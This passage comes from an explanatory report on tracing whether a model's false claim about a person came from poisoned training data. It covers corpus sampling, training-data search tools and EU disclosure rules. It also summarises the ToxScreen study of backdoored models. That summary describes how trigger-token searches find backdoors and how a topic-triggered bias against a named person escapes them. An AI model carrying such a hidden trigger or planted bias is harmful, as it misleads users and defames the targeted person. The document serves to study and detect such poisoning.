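The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, on models trained on no more than 5.6 billion tokens. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 that sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents. A random sample of that size would have about a 1 in 220 chance of including any particular page. This was enough for the team to learn what kinds of writing support social reasoning,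 but it would usually miss a single hoax page.

### Testing a model for poisoning

Another approach is to examine the model itself for signs of tampering. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, like the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. They tested whether an auditor who has a model's weights and knows what behavior to look for could find the trigger without the training data or a clean copy of the model.

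In the best method, the researchers added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which an actual auditor couldn't be sure of doing. Ranking first can also mean little, because in one model 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behavior.

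One kind of backdoor in ToxScreen somewhat resembles a false belief about a person. The researchers trained six models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, with no special trigger phrase. The strongest version of each model wrote negatively in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. Hughes and colleagues note that searching for trigger tokens can't reveal this attack, and that an auditor would already have to suspect who the target was.

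ToxScreen's methods would therefore probably not find the false belief about the drummer unless somebody already suspected it, and that person could ask the model directly. An auditor could adapt the token search by trying 24,000 musicians' names and collecting every claim of an arrest. That might find the false claim about the drummer, but also real arrests, mix-ups and inventions, and someone would have to check each one.

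Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. But they measured the change against a clean version of the model, which their auditor doesn't have.

### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can't search the training data or examine the weights of most commercial models. They can still vary the questions, read cited pages and compare models, but these tests can only provide evidence for or against a fabricated page being the cause, not proof. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies are most secretive about training data and computing power.

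European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official form is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to PYMNTS, developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of data, while smaller companies must list the top 5%. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that the published summaries were very hard to find.

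Even a complete set of summaries would be little help to the drummer. A new content farm with a few hundred articles is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. A large site such as Medium might be, but its name on the list wouldn't show whether a particular false article from the site had passed the filters.

A search service would be much more useful. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work with any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could let people search that data for a name or phrase without releasing it. Each result would need to include the web address, the crawl date and the number of copies used in training. The company would also have to limit access, because such a tool can expose private information.

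With this service, the drummer could learn whether the arrest story was in the model's training text. If it was, the developer could test its effect by training two small models, one with the story and one without it. If a thorough search found neither the story nor a paraphrase, getting the page taken down would probably not correct the model's closed-book answers.
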